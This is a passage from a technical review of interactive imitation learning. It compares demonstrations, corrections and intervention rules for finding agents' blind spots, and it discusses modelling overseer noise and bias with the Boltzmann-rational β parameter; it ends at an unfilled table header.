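Some recent methods use disagreement to predict when a human would intervene, so that nobody has to watch the agent all the time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces a mechanism, AIM, that trains a network to score the agent's actions. In states where the expert has given an action, the target score for that action is −1. The target for the agent's action is +1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a threshold or, when actions are discrete, if they differ at all. Another training term spreads the scores to earlier states, so that the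 agent can ask for help before it gets into trouble. The agent asks when its score would be among the highest 5% on the states it has recorded while acting alone.

The distance threshold is the average squared distance between the agent's and the expert's actions in the data collected at the start. It therefore depends on how much the early agent's actions differed from the expert's, and does not measure how large a difference causes harm.

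In a driving simulator, agents trained with AIM completed 82% of test routes after 2,000 steps of expert involvement, compared with 58% and 60% for two methods that ask for help mainly when the agent is uncertain. The expert, a trained program, completed 84%. In the first two runs, which gave AIM its initial examples of intervention, the expert stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the agent's. AIM was therefore learning to reproduce a disagreement rule, and its success does not show that people follow such a rule. In *Q-OIL*, stalled progress predicted people's takeovers better than the quality of the robot's latest action did.

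Treating disagreement as error also limits what the agent can learn. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, describe a student that wants to overtake a slow car while its cautious teacher prefers to stay behind. If the teacher takes control at every disagreement, the student never gets to overtake. Their alternative lets the teacher intervene only if

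V(s) − Q(s, a_student) > ε,

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from acting itself, and Q(s, a_student) is the return it expects if the student acts once and the teacher then continues. This is close to the lenient acceptability function, with ε in place of δ.

Xue and colleagues proved that the shared driving then scores at most (1 − β)ε/(1 − γ) below the teacher's own driving, where γ is the discount on future rewards and β is the teacher's share of control, weighted towards states where the two differ most. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 8 points. The corresponding guarantee for a rule based on differing actions contains 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ), which at this discount is 10,000 instead of 100. In their driving simulations, students outperformed mediocre teachers under the value rule, while a method that intervened on differing actions kept them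 close to the teacher's level. However, the value rule requires a reward signal from which the teacher can estimate values, and many tasks that people teach by demonstration do not have one.

Another option is to monitor progress on the task instead of comparing actions. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model that takes the robot's camera images and a description of the task, and estimates how much of the task is complete. The robot requests help if this estimate drops sharply or stops rising. On four simulated tasks, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96%, which is the average of the share of failed runs that triggered a request and the share of successful runs that did not. The method was also used on four tasks with a real robot arm, where human operators took over on request.

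When a task has several good solutions, progress is a fairer test of an agent's action than agreement with the human's action, since gripping an object from the left or the right can advance the task equally well. However, progress is a poor test for harm that does not slow the task down. A car that drives past an ambulance still gets closer to its destination, so a progress estimate based only on the route would give no reason to ask for help.

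## Which failures does each kind of feedback reveal?

Demonstrations mostly reveal failures in situations the overseer reaches, while corrections mostly reveal failures in situations the agent reaches. The most direct evidence comes from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who hid one feature from the agent in two video games and compared the five ways of collecting labels.

### Two games with a hidden feature

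In Catcher, fruit falls straight down from a random position at the top of the screen, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. The agent observes only the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's position. In the training version, it earns more the closer the paddle is to being under the fruit. The test version is the same in the left half of the screen, but some of the fruit in the right half is harmful. The agent earns more by staying away from harmful fruit and loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath it. Since the agent cannot tell the two kinds of fruit apart, it approaches both.

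In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes by making it fly up or letting gravity pull it down. The agent observes the heights of the pipes, the distance to them, and the bird's height and speed. In training, it earns 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and gets a small bonus for flying high. The test version has steel and copper pipes, which look the same to the agent. Copper pipes near the ground let strong wind through, so the bird should approach them low. The agent loses 100 points if the bird flies high there.

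The overseer was a program that had learned the test version with the hidden feature visible. The researchers used a strict overseer and a lenient one, and the lenient one objected to the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in FlappyBird.

### Scores for finding blind spots

The table gives F1 scores for how well the agent could tell blind spots from safe states in Catcher, both in states that had received feedback ("seen") and in states that had not ("unseen"). If the agent flags as many states as there are blind spots, the F1 score is the share of its flags that are right.

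| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability labels on random states | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Action mismatches on random states | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches unreviewed | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |

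The choice of states mattered more than the accuracy of the labels. With a lenient overseer and random states, raw mismatch labels scored at least as well as acceptability labels, because the Dawid-Skene algorithm could allow for the false alarms. Collecting mismatch labels along the overseer's route instead of at random states cut the score on unseen states from 0.833 to 0.274. Corrections scored 0.520 and reviewed demonstrations scored 0.152, although both use direct judgements of the agent's action and differ only in whose policy leads to the states.

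The three methods that follow a route scored about the same when the overseer was strict. A strict overseer redirects the agent whenever it departs from the best action, so a corrected run soon resembles a demonstration. A lenient overseer steps in only when the agent is about to make a serious mistake, so the labels fall on states closer to the danger. But strict and lenient scores are not directly comparable, because how strict the overseer is also determines which states count as blind spots.

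### Near the fruit and far from it

Suppose a harmful fruit is falling three columns to the right of the paddle. An overseer giving a demonstration moves left, increasing the distance to four columns and then five. The agent would have moved right each time, so each state produces a mismatch. A lenient overseer reviewing these mismatches marks them all "acceptable", because one step towards a fruit that far away does little harm. If the agent plays under supervision instead, it moves right until it is one column away, and the overseer then stops it from going underneath the fruit.

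| Columns from the harmful fruit | Demonstration, unreviewed | Demonstration, reviewed | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unacceptable | Acceptable | No label |
| 3 | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2 | No label | No label | Acceptable |
| 1 | No label | No label | Unacceptable |
| 0 | No label | No label | No label |

Neither version of the demonstration includes a state within two columns of the fruit, and more demonstrations from similar starting positions would not add one. The corrections include a true warning at one column.

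Robot data follows a similar pattern. *WALL-SS* (2026), which trains models to predict the results of a robot's actions, describes operators who record demonstrations by starting from a valid position, making a nearly standard movement and keeping the recording if it succeeds. Corrections come from the states where an imperfect policy gets stuck. The training data keeps both the failed and the corrected attempt from closely matched conditions, giving the model a direct comparison. Ablett and colleagues likewise found that failure predictors based on a model's uncertainty were only partly effective, which they attributed to the predictors not learning directly from examples of non-expert behaviour.

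### False alarms that kept the agent safe

A further test measured whether finding blind spots helps the agent avoid them. The agent played the games and asked the overseer for the best action whenever it predicted a blind spot. The table gives the results for FlappyBird.

| Agent | Strict: reward | Strict: states where it asked | Lenient: reward | Lenient: states where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
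| Always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Trained on corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Trained on unreviewed mismatches | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Trained on reviewed mismatches | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |

With a lenient overseer, the agent trained on corrections closed 58% of the performance gap between never asking and always asking, even though it asked in only 14% of states. The agent trained on unreviewed mismatches asked more often but closed only 39% of the gap. The agent trained on reviewed mismatches did worse than one that never asked, although reviewed mismatches are more accurate labels.

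The review had removed the false alarms that were keeping the agent out of danger. As the agent approaches a copper pipe, the overseer demonstrates flying low, while the agent would fly higher. The difference is harmless at first, so a lenient reviewer marks the agent's action as acceptable. The agent then climbs, without asking for help, into a region that no demonstration covers and where nothing prompts it to ask. If the mismatches are not reviewed, the agent asks early and the overseer keeps it low. Likewise, in the Catcher example, a false alarm three columns from the fruit prompts the overseer to send the paddle the other way.

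Reviewing the mismatches also left few "unacceptable" labels, so Dawid-Skene had a poor basis for estimating how common blind spots were. The agent used this estimate to set its threshold for asking for help.

The reviewed labels were correct by their own definition, under which an action is rated by the loss it causes if the best actions follow. Suppose the agent loses 2 points by taking a step towards the fruit if the overseer takes over immediately, and the lenient overseer objects only to losses above 20. Every step except the last is then acceptable, but an agent that takes all of them loses 100 points. Asking the reviewer whether the agent could safely continue alone after each step might have revealed the problem at the first step, but that question is harder because the reviewer has to predict what the agent will do next.

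False alarms helped in these games because they occurred on the way to the danger and the overseer's answer led the agent away from it. They would not help if the overseer and the agent drove identically until the ambulance appeared. They also lead to unnecessary requests.

The strict overseer's results give a rough idea of how much these rewards vary for reasons other than reviewing. A strict overseer rejects every mismatch, so reviewing should change almost nothing, yet the rewards for the two kinds of demonstration differed by 47 points. Chance or the different Dawid-Skene settings could explain this. The lenient overseer's differences of 61 points between corrections and unreviewed mismatches, and 57 points between reviewed mismatches and never asking, are therefore weak evidence. The 187-point drop after reviewing is harder to attribute to chance.

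In their 2020 extension, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and caution in Catcher. When the overseer demonstrated varied acceptable moves instead of optimal ones, the labels became more accurate, but the agent's requests fell from 29% of states to 15% and its reward fell from 45 to −10. The agent earned the highest reward, 54, with the least accurate labels, when the researchers cut short its training in the simulator. It then made requests in 51% of states. The poor training also helped by accident, because a badly trained agent sometimes fails to approach harmful fruit.

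These results don't justify leaving errors in the labels. With the varied demonstrations, the classifier gave a randomly chosen blind spot a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe state about 96% of the time, compared with 60% for optimal demonstrations. Lowering the threshold for asking would therefore make the agent trained on varied demonstrations more cautious. It would do less for an agent trained on reviewed demonstrations, which has almost no examples of danger from which to learn how to rank states by risk.

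### Danger that corrections stop short of

In the fruit example, corrections provide no labels for positions directly under the fruit, because the overseer always intervenes before the agent gets there. In Catcher with a lenient overseer, this gap reduced the agent's reward more than unreviewed mismatches did, although the agent asked for help less often. The agent had not learned to move away when a game began with the paddle already close to a harmful fruit.

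To check this explanation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent play without interruption while the overseer only recorded labels. The agent earned much more when it later played with help. Outside a game, collecting labels this way would mean letting the accidents happen.

They found a safer substitute. The agent first uses the corrected runs to estimate which state each action leads to, then copies every "unacceptable" label to the states it would probably have reached over the next few steps. In the example, the warning at one column would spread to the position under the fruit. In Catcher this worked about as well as letting the agent run uninterrupted, and in FlappyBird it brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks. The method deliberately adds false alarms by labeling some safe states "unacceptable", but it puts them where the agent's own actions were leading.

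Reward also rose in both games as the researchers added corrections to a fixed set of demonstration labels, 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird. Because the corrections added more labels as well as different states, this test does not separate the benefits of the two.

All these results make corrections look better than they would with real overseers, because the simulated overseer interrupts exactly when an action is unacceptable. Real overseers miss some failures, interrupt some good actions and react late. Ramakrishnan and colleagues list delay and tests with people as future work. A late takeover might improve coverage by letting the agent get closer to the danger, but it would attach the warning to the wrong step and sometimes come after the accident.

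The games are also small enough that the agent often returns to the same state and collects many labels there. It observes three numbers in one game and five in the other, and has at most three actions. A robot's camera, by contrast, rarely records exactly the same image twice. The researchers suggest grouping similar states first, but this would add errors.

### Robots that lack the relevant concept

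Experiments with real people suggest that both demonstrations and corrections can show a robot that something is missing from its model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that tries to infer what a person cares about when it carries a cup of coffee. The robot knows a few features, such as distance from the table or from a laptop, and looks for the weights on them that best explain the person's behaviour. It treats the probability of a demonstrated movement *x* as proportional to

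exp(−β · θᵀΦ(x)),

where Φ(x) lists the movement's features, θ contains the weights, and β measures how closely the person seems to follow them. If β is low whatever the weights, the person may care about something that the robot does not represent.

Twelve people guided the robot's arm from a shelf to a table. When they tried to protect the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for all weights. The robot could therefore detect that its features did not explain the demonstrations.

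The robot sometimes failed to recognise this when the person started in a different position, even though the arm's start and end points were the same. From that position, some demonstrations that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from them with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. This resembles the problem with the white car, because a known feature is mistaken for the one that matters.

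In the corrections experiment, 12 other people each pushed the arm once during a movement. The robot compared the effort of the push with the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features in its model. An inefficient push suggests that the person was trying to change something outside those features. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the model included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The two experiments used different people and calculations, so they don't show whether demonstrations or corrections are better at revealing a missing feature.

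In another study, also with 12 people, the robot learned less from pushes that it could not explain. This reduced unintended changes to its behaviour, such as altering its distance from the table when the person only wanted the cup upright. But the robot still could not learn what the person wanted.

### Overseers with blind spots of their own

An overseer can reveal a failure only if they recognise it. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, tested what happens when both the agent and the human have blind spots. On a simulated three-lane road, the agent made mistakes near ambulances and a simulated human made them near trucks. The agent could detect ambulances in this experiment, but it had learned to ignore them because the simulator it trained in contained none.

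The method uses mismatches between the human's and the agent's actions to infer which of them is likely to be wrong. It first fits a simple model to the demonstrations and looks for features that affect the human's actions but that the agent ignores. If the two disagree when such a feature is present, such as a nearby ambulance, the method attributes the error to the agent. Otherwise it attributes the error to the human. In the simulator, where the researchers assume that the agent acts optimally, a predicted human action also counts as a blind spot if it is much worse than the agent's. Two classifiers then estimate each side's risk of error, and the side with the lower risk takes control.

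In this game and a variant of Catcher, shared control earned almost as much reward as the best possible hand-offs and much more than the human or the agent alone. It stopped working when the researchers skipped feature selection. The simulator had green trees and the test road had red ones. Although an agent does not necessarily fail in a new situation, the method treated red trees as a sign of agent blind spots and always gave control to the human.

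The method also has to estimate how common each side's blind spots are. With *a* for the share of states where only the agent fails, *h* for the share where only the human fails and *n* for the share where neither does, it solves

h/(h + n) = share of human blind spots in the simulator data,
a/(a + n) = share of agent blind spots in the demonstrations,
a + h + n = 1.

Shares of 20% and 25% would give about 16% for *h*, 21% for *a* and 63% for *n*. These three shares add up to 100%, so none is left for situations in which both sides fail, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they do not handle.

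Real people can have persistent blind spots too. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, asked people to memorise three recipes and prepare 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked alike. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors. Confusing salt and sugar accounted for 7.2 percentage points, and forgetting and other slips for the remaining 16.8.

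The researchers then tested whether a model could infer which ingredients each person was unable to identify. Although the model was given the right actions and told which of the person's actions were errors, it identified exactly the right pair only about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. It did very poorly when the researchers fixed the rate of ordinary slips at 1%, because it then attributed the other slips to additional blind spots. An agent that depends on the same person for its labels would have a harder task, because it would not be told which actions were errors.

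### Sorting failures by the feedback that finds them

A demonstration can reveal a failure if the overseer reaches the situation where the agent fails and acts differently from the agent there. A correction can reveal it if the agent reaches that situation under supervision and the overseer notices in time. These conditions divide failures into four groups: those that both kinds of feedback can reveal, those that only demonstrations can, those that only corrections can, and those that neither can. The division follows from how the signals work and fits the results from the games, but the experiments measured overall scores and did not count the failures in each group.

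| Found by | Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Serious mistakes in situations that the overseer's and the agent's routes share | Driving past an ambulance on an ordinary road |
| Demonstrations only | Mistakes in situations that the agent avoids, or mistakes too slight or sudden for the overseer to interrupt | Returning to the lane too early after overtaking, for an agent that normally stays behind lorries |
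| Corrections only | Mistakes in situations that result from the agent's earlier errors | Steering further off the road from the hard shoulder |
| Neither | Mistakes in situations that neither route includes, or that the overseer does not recognise as mistakes | Driving past an ambulance when none appears during training |

The entries for demonstrations assume that the learner treats mismatches with the demonstrations as possible failures. Someone still has to separate these from harmless differences, and in the games a lenient review also discarded useful warnings. Which group a failure belongs to also depends on how strict the overseer is. A stricter overseer interrupts slight mistakes, which moves some failures from "demonstrations only" to "both", but also keeps the agent out of situations it would reach only through its own errors.

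Failures in the last group may leave no trace. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses road tests in which a safety driver takes over when an automated car misses a problem. Sometimes neither the car nor the driver recognises a dangerous situation, and only luck prevents an accident. The record of that drive looks the same as that of a safe one. According to the paper, a driver's chance of stepping in successfully also depends on the kinds of failure the car produces, which change as its software changes. A driver who reliably caught the old version's mistakes may miss those of the new one.

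Acceptability labels on random states can cover situations on neither route, which is why they scored so well in Catcher. But they cannot expose a danger that the labeller does not recognise. In the kitchen, a participant who mistook the sugar for salt would probably have approved if a robot had made the same choice.

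## Can a learner estimate how unreliable each kind of feedback is?

A learner can estimate how often an overseer makes random mistakes by first watching them work towards a goal it already knows. Without further assumptions, it cannot tell the overseer's consistent mistakes from their preferences. Most research on this problem uses one model of human error, in which people usually choose what they want and make minor mistakes more often than serious ones.

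### Feedback as a choice between options

The model gives each option a reward, a number for how much the overseer wants the result. The probability that the overseer picks option *c* is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the available options and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Researchers call such a person noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational. MILE, the model of takeovers described earlier, assumes the same exponential rule.

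Suppose pulling over for an ambulance is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0. At β = 0.5, the overseer pulls over with probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), or 62%. At β = 5, the probability is 99.3%. If carrying on were worth 0.9, an overseer with β = 5 would pull over only 62% of the time, because the two options are nearly equal in value.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that many kinds of feedback fit this formula once the learner specifies what the person could have done instead.

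| Feedback | What the overseer chose from | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path they could have shown | That path |
| Correction by pushing the robot | Every push they could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Stop | Switching the robot off or doing nothing | Staying where it is, or finishing the planned path |

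The options a human chooses from determine what the learner can infer. In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. A demonstration shows both that the robot should reach the goal and that it should avoid the rug. A correction shows only that it should avoid the rug, because every corrected path still ends at the goal.

Nobody observes the full set of options the person had, so the learner may get that set wrong. For example, a joystick makes straight lines easy, and a learner that assumes every curve was equally available will mistake the straight lines for a preference. Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from which kind of feedback a person chooses, since someone who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it.

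The learner combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind. Suppose a demonstration with β = 5 favours pulling over by one unit of reward, and a correction with β = 0.5 favours carrying on by the same amount. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the overseer wants the car to pull over are e^(5 − 0.5), or about 90 to 1. A learner that used β = 1 for both would give the two goals equal probability.

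### Fitting β on tasks with known goals

Researchers often set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues instead estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and stops. They gave a person a known reward function, collected feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from new feedback.

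The simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares, where each colour was worth a different amount. Calibration used five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. When the simulated people were very noisy, inferences made with the fitted β were much better than those made with β = 1, and almost as good as those made with the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, for three reasons:

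1. If the overseer never makes a mistake, the true reward function explains their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes.
2. A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident in whatever the choices suggest.
3. If the overseer picks an option that is worse than the best one by an amount *d*, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β · d). For *d* = 1, this limit is 0.61 at β = 0.5 and 0.007 at β = 5, so a learner that assumes a high β almost rules out the truth after one mistake.

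In the ambulance example, an overseer with β = 0.5 wrongly carries on 38% of the time. Suppose the learner initially considers a one-unit preference for either action equally likely. After one such mistake, a learner that assumes β = 5 is 99.3% sure of the wrong goal. The opposite error, assuming β = 0.5 when the overseer's β is 5, only slows learning. The learner then needs ten consistent choices to become as confident as it should have been after one.

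Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain. This advice is safer for interpreting feedback than for deciding what feedback to request. In one simulation, people were far more reliable at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and did not choose its questions well.

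### When comparisons are more informative than demonstrations

A demonstrator chooses from many more options than someone comparing two paths, so a good demonstration can reveal more. But Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were very noisy, even when β was the same for both.

A simplified version of their explanation has ten possible paths. The overseer wants the robot to keep either left or right, and one path keeps left while another keeps right. The path the overseer wants is worth 1, the opposite path is worth −1, and the other eight are worth 0 whichever side the overseer prefers. A demonstrator picks one of these eight uninformative paths 78% of the time at β = 0.5, but only 5% of the time at β = 5. A comparison between the left and right paths removes the uninformative options.

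The learner has to know which comparison to make, though. If the overseer might care about any of 20 things, most comparisons will be about something irrelevant, while a careful demonstrator can immediately show which one matters, so demonstrations regain their advantage as β rises.

The researchers also tested seven people aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. They deliberately made demonstrating difficult by having the marker move six times a second and continue in its last direction if the person pressed no key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

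For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the trials are not independent. The difference in reliability was also built into the controls. The study shows that calibration can detect such a difference, but not that demonstrations are generally less reliable than comparisons. It did not include corrections.

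### Simulated noise in six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did include corrections, but all their feedback was simulated. They tested six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including robot walking and motorway driving. To create a correction, they took up to 50 steps of an agent's behaviour, ran trained expert programs from the same starting state, and kept the best expert run if it beat the original. Demonstrations used the same expert runs. The learner compared each correction with the behaviour it replaced, and each demonstration with random behaviour.

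The researchers then added noise, using a method suited to each kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Simulated noise |
|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 10 | Random error in the rating |
| Comparisons and corrections | Random error in the value of each run, which reverses the label if it changes which run is better |
| Demonstrations | Random error in the recorded states and actions |
| Descriptions, which score a group of similar situations | Random error in the group's score |
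| Comparisons between two descriptions | Random error in the scores, which can reverse the label |

Even without noise, the rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true rewards less closely than those learned from the other kinds of feedback. As noise rose, the match worsened less for demonstrations than for ratings and comparisons, partly because the match for demonstrations was already low.

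A less accurate reward did not always produce a worse agent. Some agents trained on demonstrations came close to expert performance on a simulated humanoid, although their learned rewards correlated only weakly with the true ones. Moderate noise sometimes improved agents trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise stopped the learner from relying too much on tiny differences between similar runs. Inaccurate rewards did more harm in other tasks, and agents learning to swim were particularly sensitive to noise.

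These simulations leave out much of what goes wrong with human feedback. The researchers added noise to demonstrations only after they were finished, so a slip never changed the rest of the run. Reversed labels mostly affected pairs of similar value, so a clearly good correction usually kept its label. No simulated overseer consistently took over late or steered too far. Corrections from people may therefore be less robust than the simulated ones appeared to be.

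Averaging the rewards learned from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for a running robot, but did no better than a typical single kind for a walking robot. In a preliminary test on the running robot, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in that test, and a simple average cannot give less weight to a weak source.

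*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) replaces averaging with a single reward function fitted to all the feedback at once. It uses a separate model of human error for each of four kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to optimal, averaging scored 55 in a grid world with a cliff and 60 in a lunar-landing simulation, while learning a single reward function from all four kinds scored 100 and 94.

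The researchers also tested what happens when the learner misjudges how unreliable a source is. In two grid worlds, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when the misjudged source was comparisons, ratings or stops. When the learner underestimated the noise in demonstrations, the method kept 38% in one world and 50% in the other.

The other feedback did not make up for this error, although each learner had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops alongside its one demonstration. The method treats every step of a demonstration as a separate choice, so one poor run may count as many pieces of evidence. This feedback was simulated too, and Baur and colleagues did not test corrections.

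### Errors that no value of β describes

A low β makes the learner infer less from every choice, but does not indicate which way the overseer tends to err. If a driver consistently steers too far, a learner that assumes the driver's choices scatter around the best angle will copy the error at any positive β, though more slowly when β is lower.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this limit with simulated demonstrators who had consistent biases. Some were short-sighted and gave too little weight to later rewards. Others were optimistic and planned as if good outcomes were more likely than they were. Fitting β gave better results than using β = 1 for the short-sighted demonstrators, but not for the optimistic ones.

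For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was about the same whatever their goal, so a calibrated value also worked on new tasks. For optimistic people, the best-fitting β varied more between goals. For extremely optimistic people, no combination of goal and β reproduced their behaviour well.

A good fit does not guarantee a correct inference either. Extremely short-sighted behaviour fitted the model closely, but many different goals explained it equally well. The learner still did worse than one that knew the exact bias.

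A learner can also let β vary between judgements. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that learns how an annotator's reliability depends on the context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β to the expected reliability of each judgement. Both papers concern people's judgements of language-model outputs. Giving less weight to suspect judgements reduces their effect, but it cannot recover the right answer if every judgement is biased in the same direction. Correcting a bias requires a model of its direction, such as the personal models of over-steering in *MIND MELD*.

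*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) assumes only that following a correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the robot's action and the best one, so it does not need to model the person's choices. Its upper limit on the robot's total loss is proportional to 1/α, which makes the limit five times as high at α = 0.2 as at α = 1. Schmittle and colleagues note that α cannot be calculated in practice. The assumption also fails when a correction makes things worse, as many apparently did in *Q-OIL*.

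### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Suppose a driver always pulls over five seconds after hearing a siren. The driver may want to pull over at once but react slowly, or may want to wait five seconds and do so perfectly. The driver could also want to block the ambulance but consistently fail. All three explanations fit every observation, so watching the driver respond to more sirens will not show which is correct.

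Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). For every possible R, some planner produces π, even if it is just the one that ignores R and always outputs π. The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even knowing exactly what the person would do in every state.

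Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this does not help. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do in each state, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
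- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs only a short addition to a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation must also specify which biases a person has and how strong they are in each situation, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it. They do show that reversing both the goal and the planner in a realistic explanation gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want.

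They conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The noisy-rational model is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that the driver wants to block the ambulance, because a driver who wanted to would block it at least some of the time.

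In calibration, researchers set the person's goal, so any departure from it must come from the planner, which the learner can then study. This works only if the person really pursues the assigned goal and makes the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a known goal may be difficult outside the laboratory. The Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates error rates without known answers, but it too relies on assumptions about which labels indicate a mistake.

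In practice, plausible explanations that are hard to tell apart are a greater danger than absurd ones. Basu and colleagues found that many students preferred to be driven more defensively than they drove. The students' driving alone could not show whether their more aggressive style was a preference or a habit. Asking them what they preferred as passengers produced new evidence, but treating that answer as the real preference is a normative assumption.

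### When a known bias helps

If a learner knows an overseer's bias, that bias can make the overseer's behaviour more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic who placed one of four values on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever that value was, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged normally. A learner that knew the driver was short-sighted gained about half the information needed to identify the value.

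Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. A perfect overseer always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly or much better. An overseer with β = 5 picks the better option 62% of the time if it is better by 0.1 and 99.3% of the time if it is better by 1. A learner that knows β can therefore use repeated choices to estimate how strongly the overseer prefers one option.

The benefit depends on having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as noisy-rational, the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the people's behaviour. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that used the noisy-rational model.

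This appears to conflict with the finding that a fitted β can help with short-sighted people, but some of the harm may have come from overconfidence as well as from choosing the wrong type of error. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 in their main test, which makes a learner very confident. Ghosal and colleagues found that raising the assumed β from 1 to 5 made inference from short-sighted demonstrations worse, and that lowering it to 0.5 helped.

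Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate in a short-sighted way, so that their goals are easier to infer. But they tested only simulated people, whose biases the researchers had chosen. With real overseers, the learner would first have to find out which biases they have, and would face the same difficulty in telling those biases from the overseers' goals.

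## How should a learner train on corrections that may be wrong?

A learner that cannot tell an overseer's mistakes from their goals still has to respond to each correction. Suppose a car drifts towards the kerb, and the driver takes the wheel and swerves back too hard. HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues) trains the car to copy the swerve. Sirius, the method introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), also trains the car to copy the swerve but gives it extra weight. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalises the drift and does not copy the swerve.

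Proxy value propagation (PVP), from *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025), scores the overseer's swerve above whatever the car was about to do. HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stores the swerve alongside the car's own driving and values both using a separate task reward. The algorithm in *Q-OIL* does the same as HIL-SERL but adds a small bonus to the swerve.

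In the table, π(s, a) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, Q(s, a) is the estimated value of that action, and *r* is the task reward. The person's action is a_H and the agent's is a_R.

| Method | Loss or reward | Assumption about the overseer | Error that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
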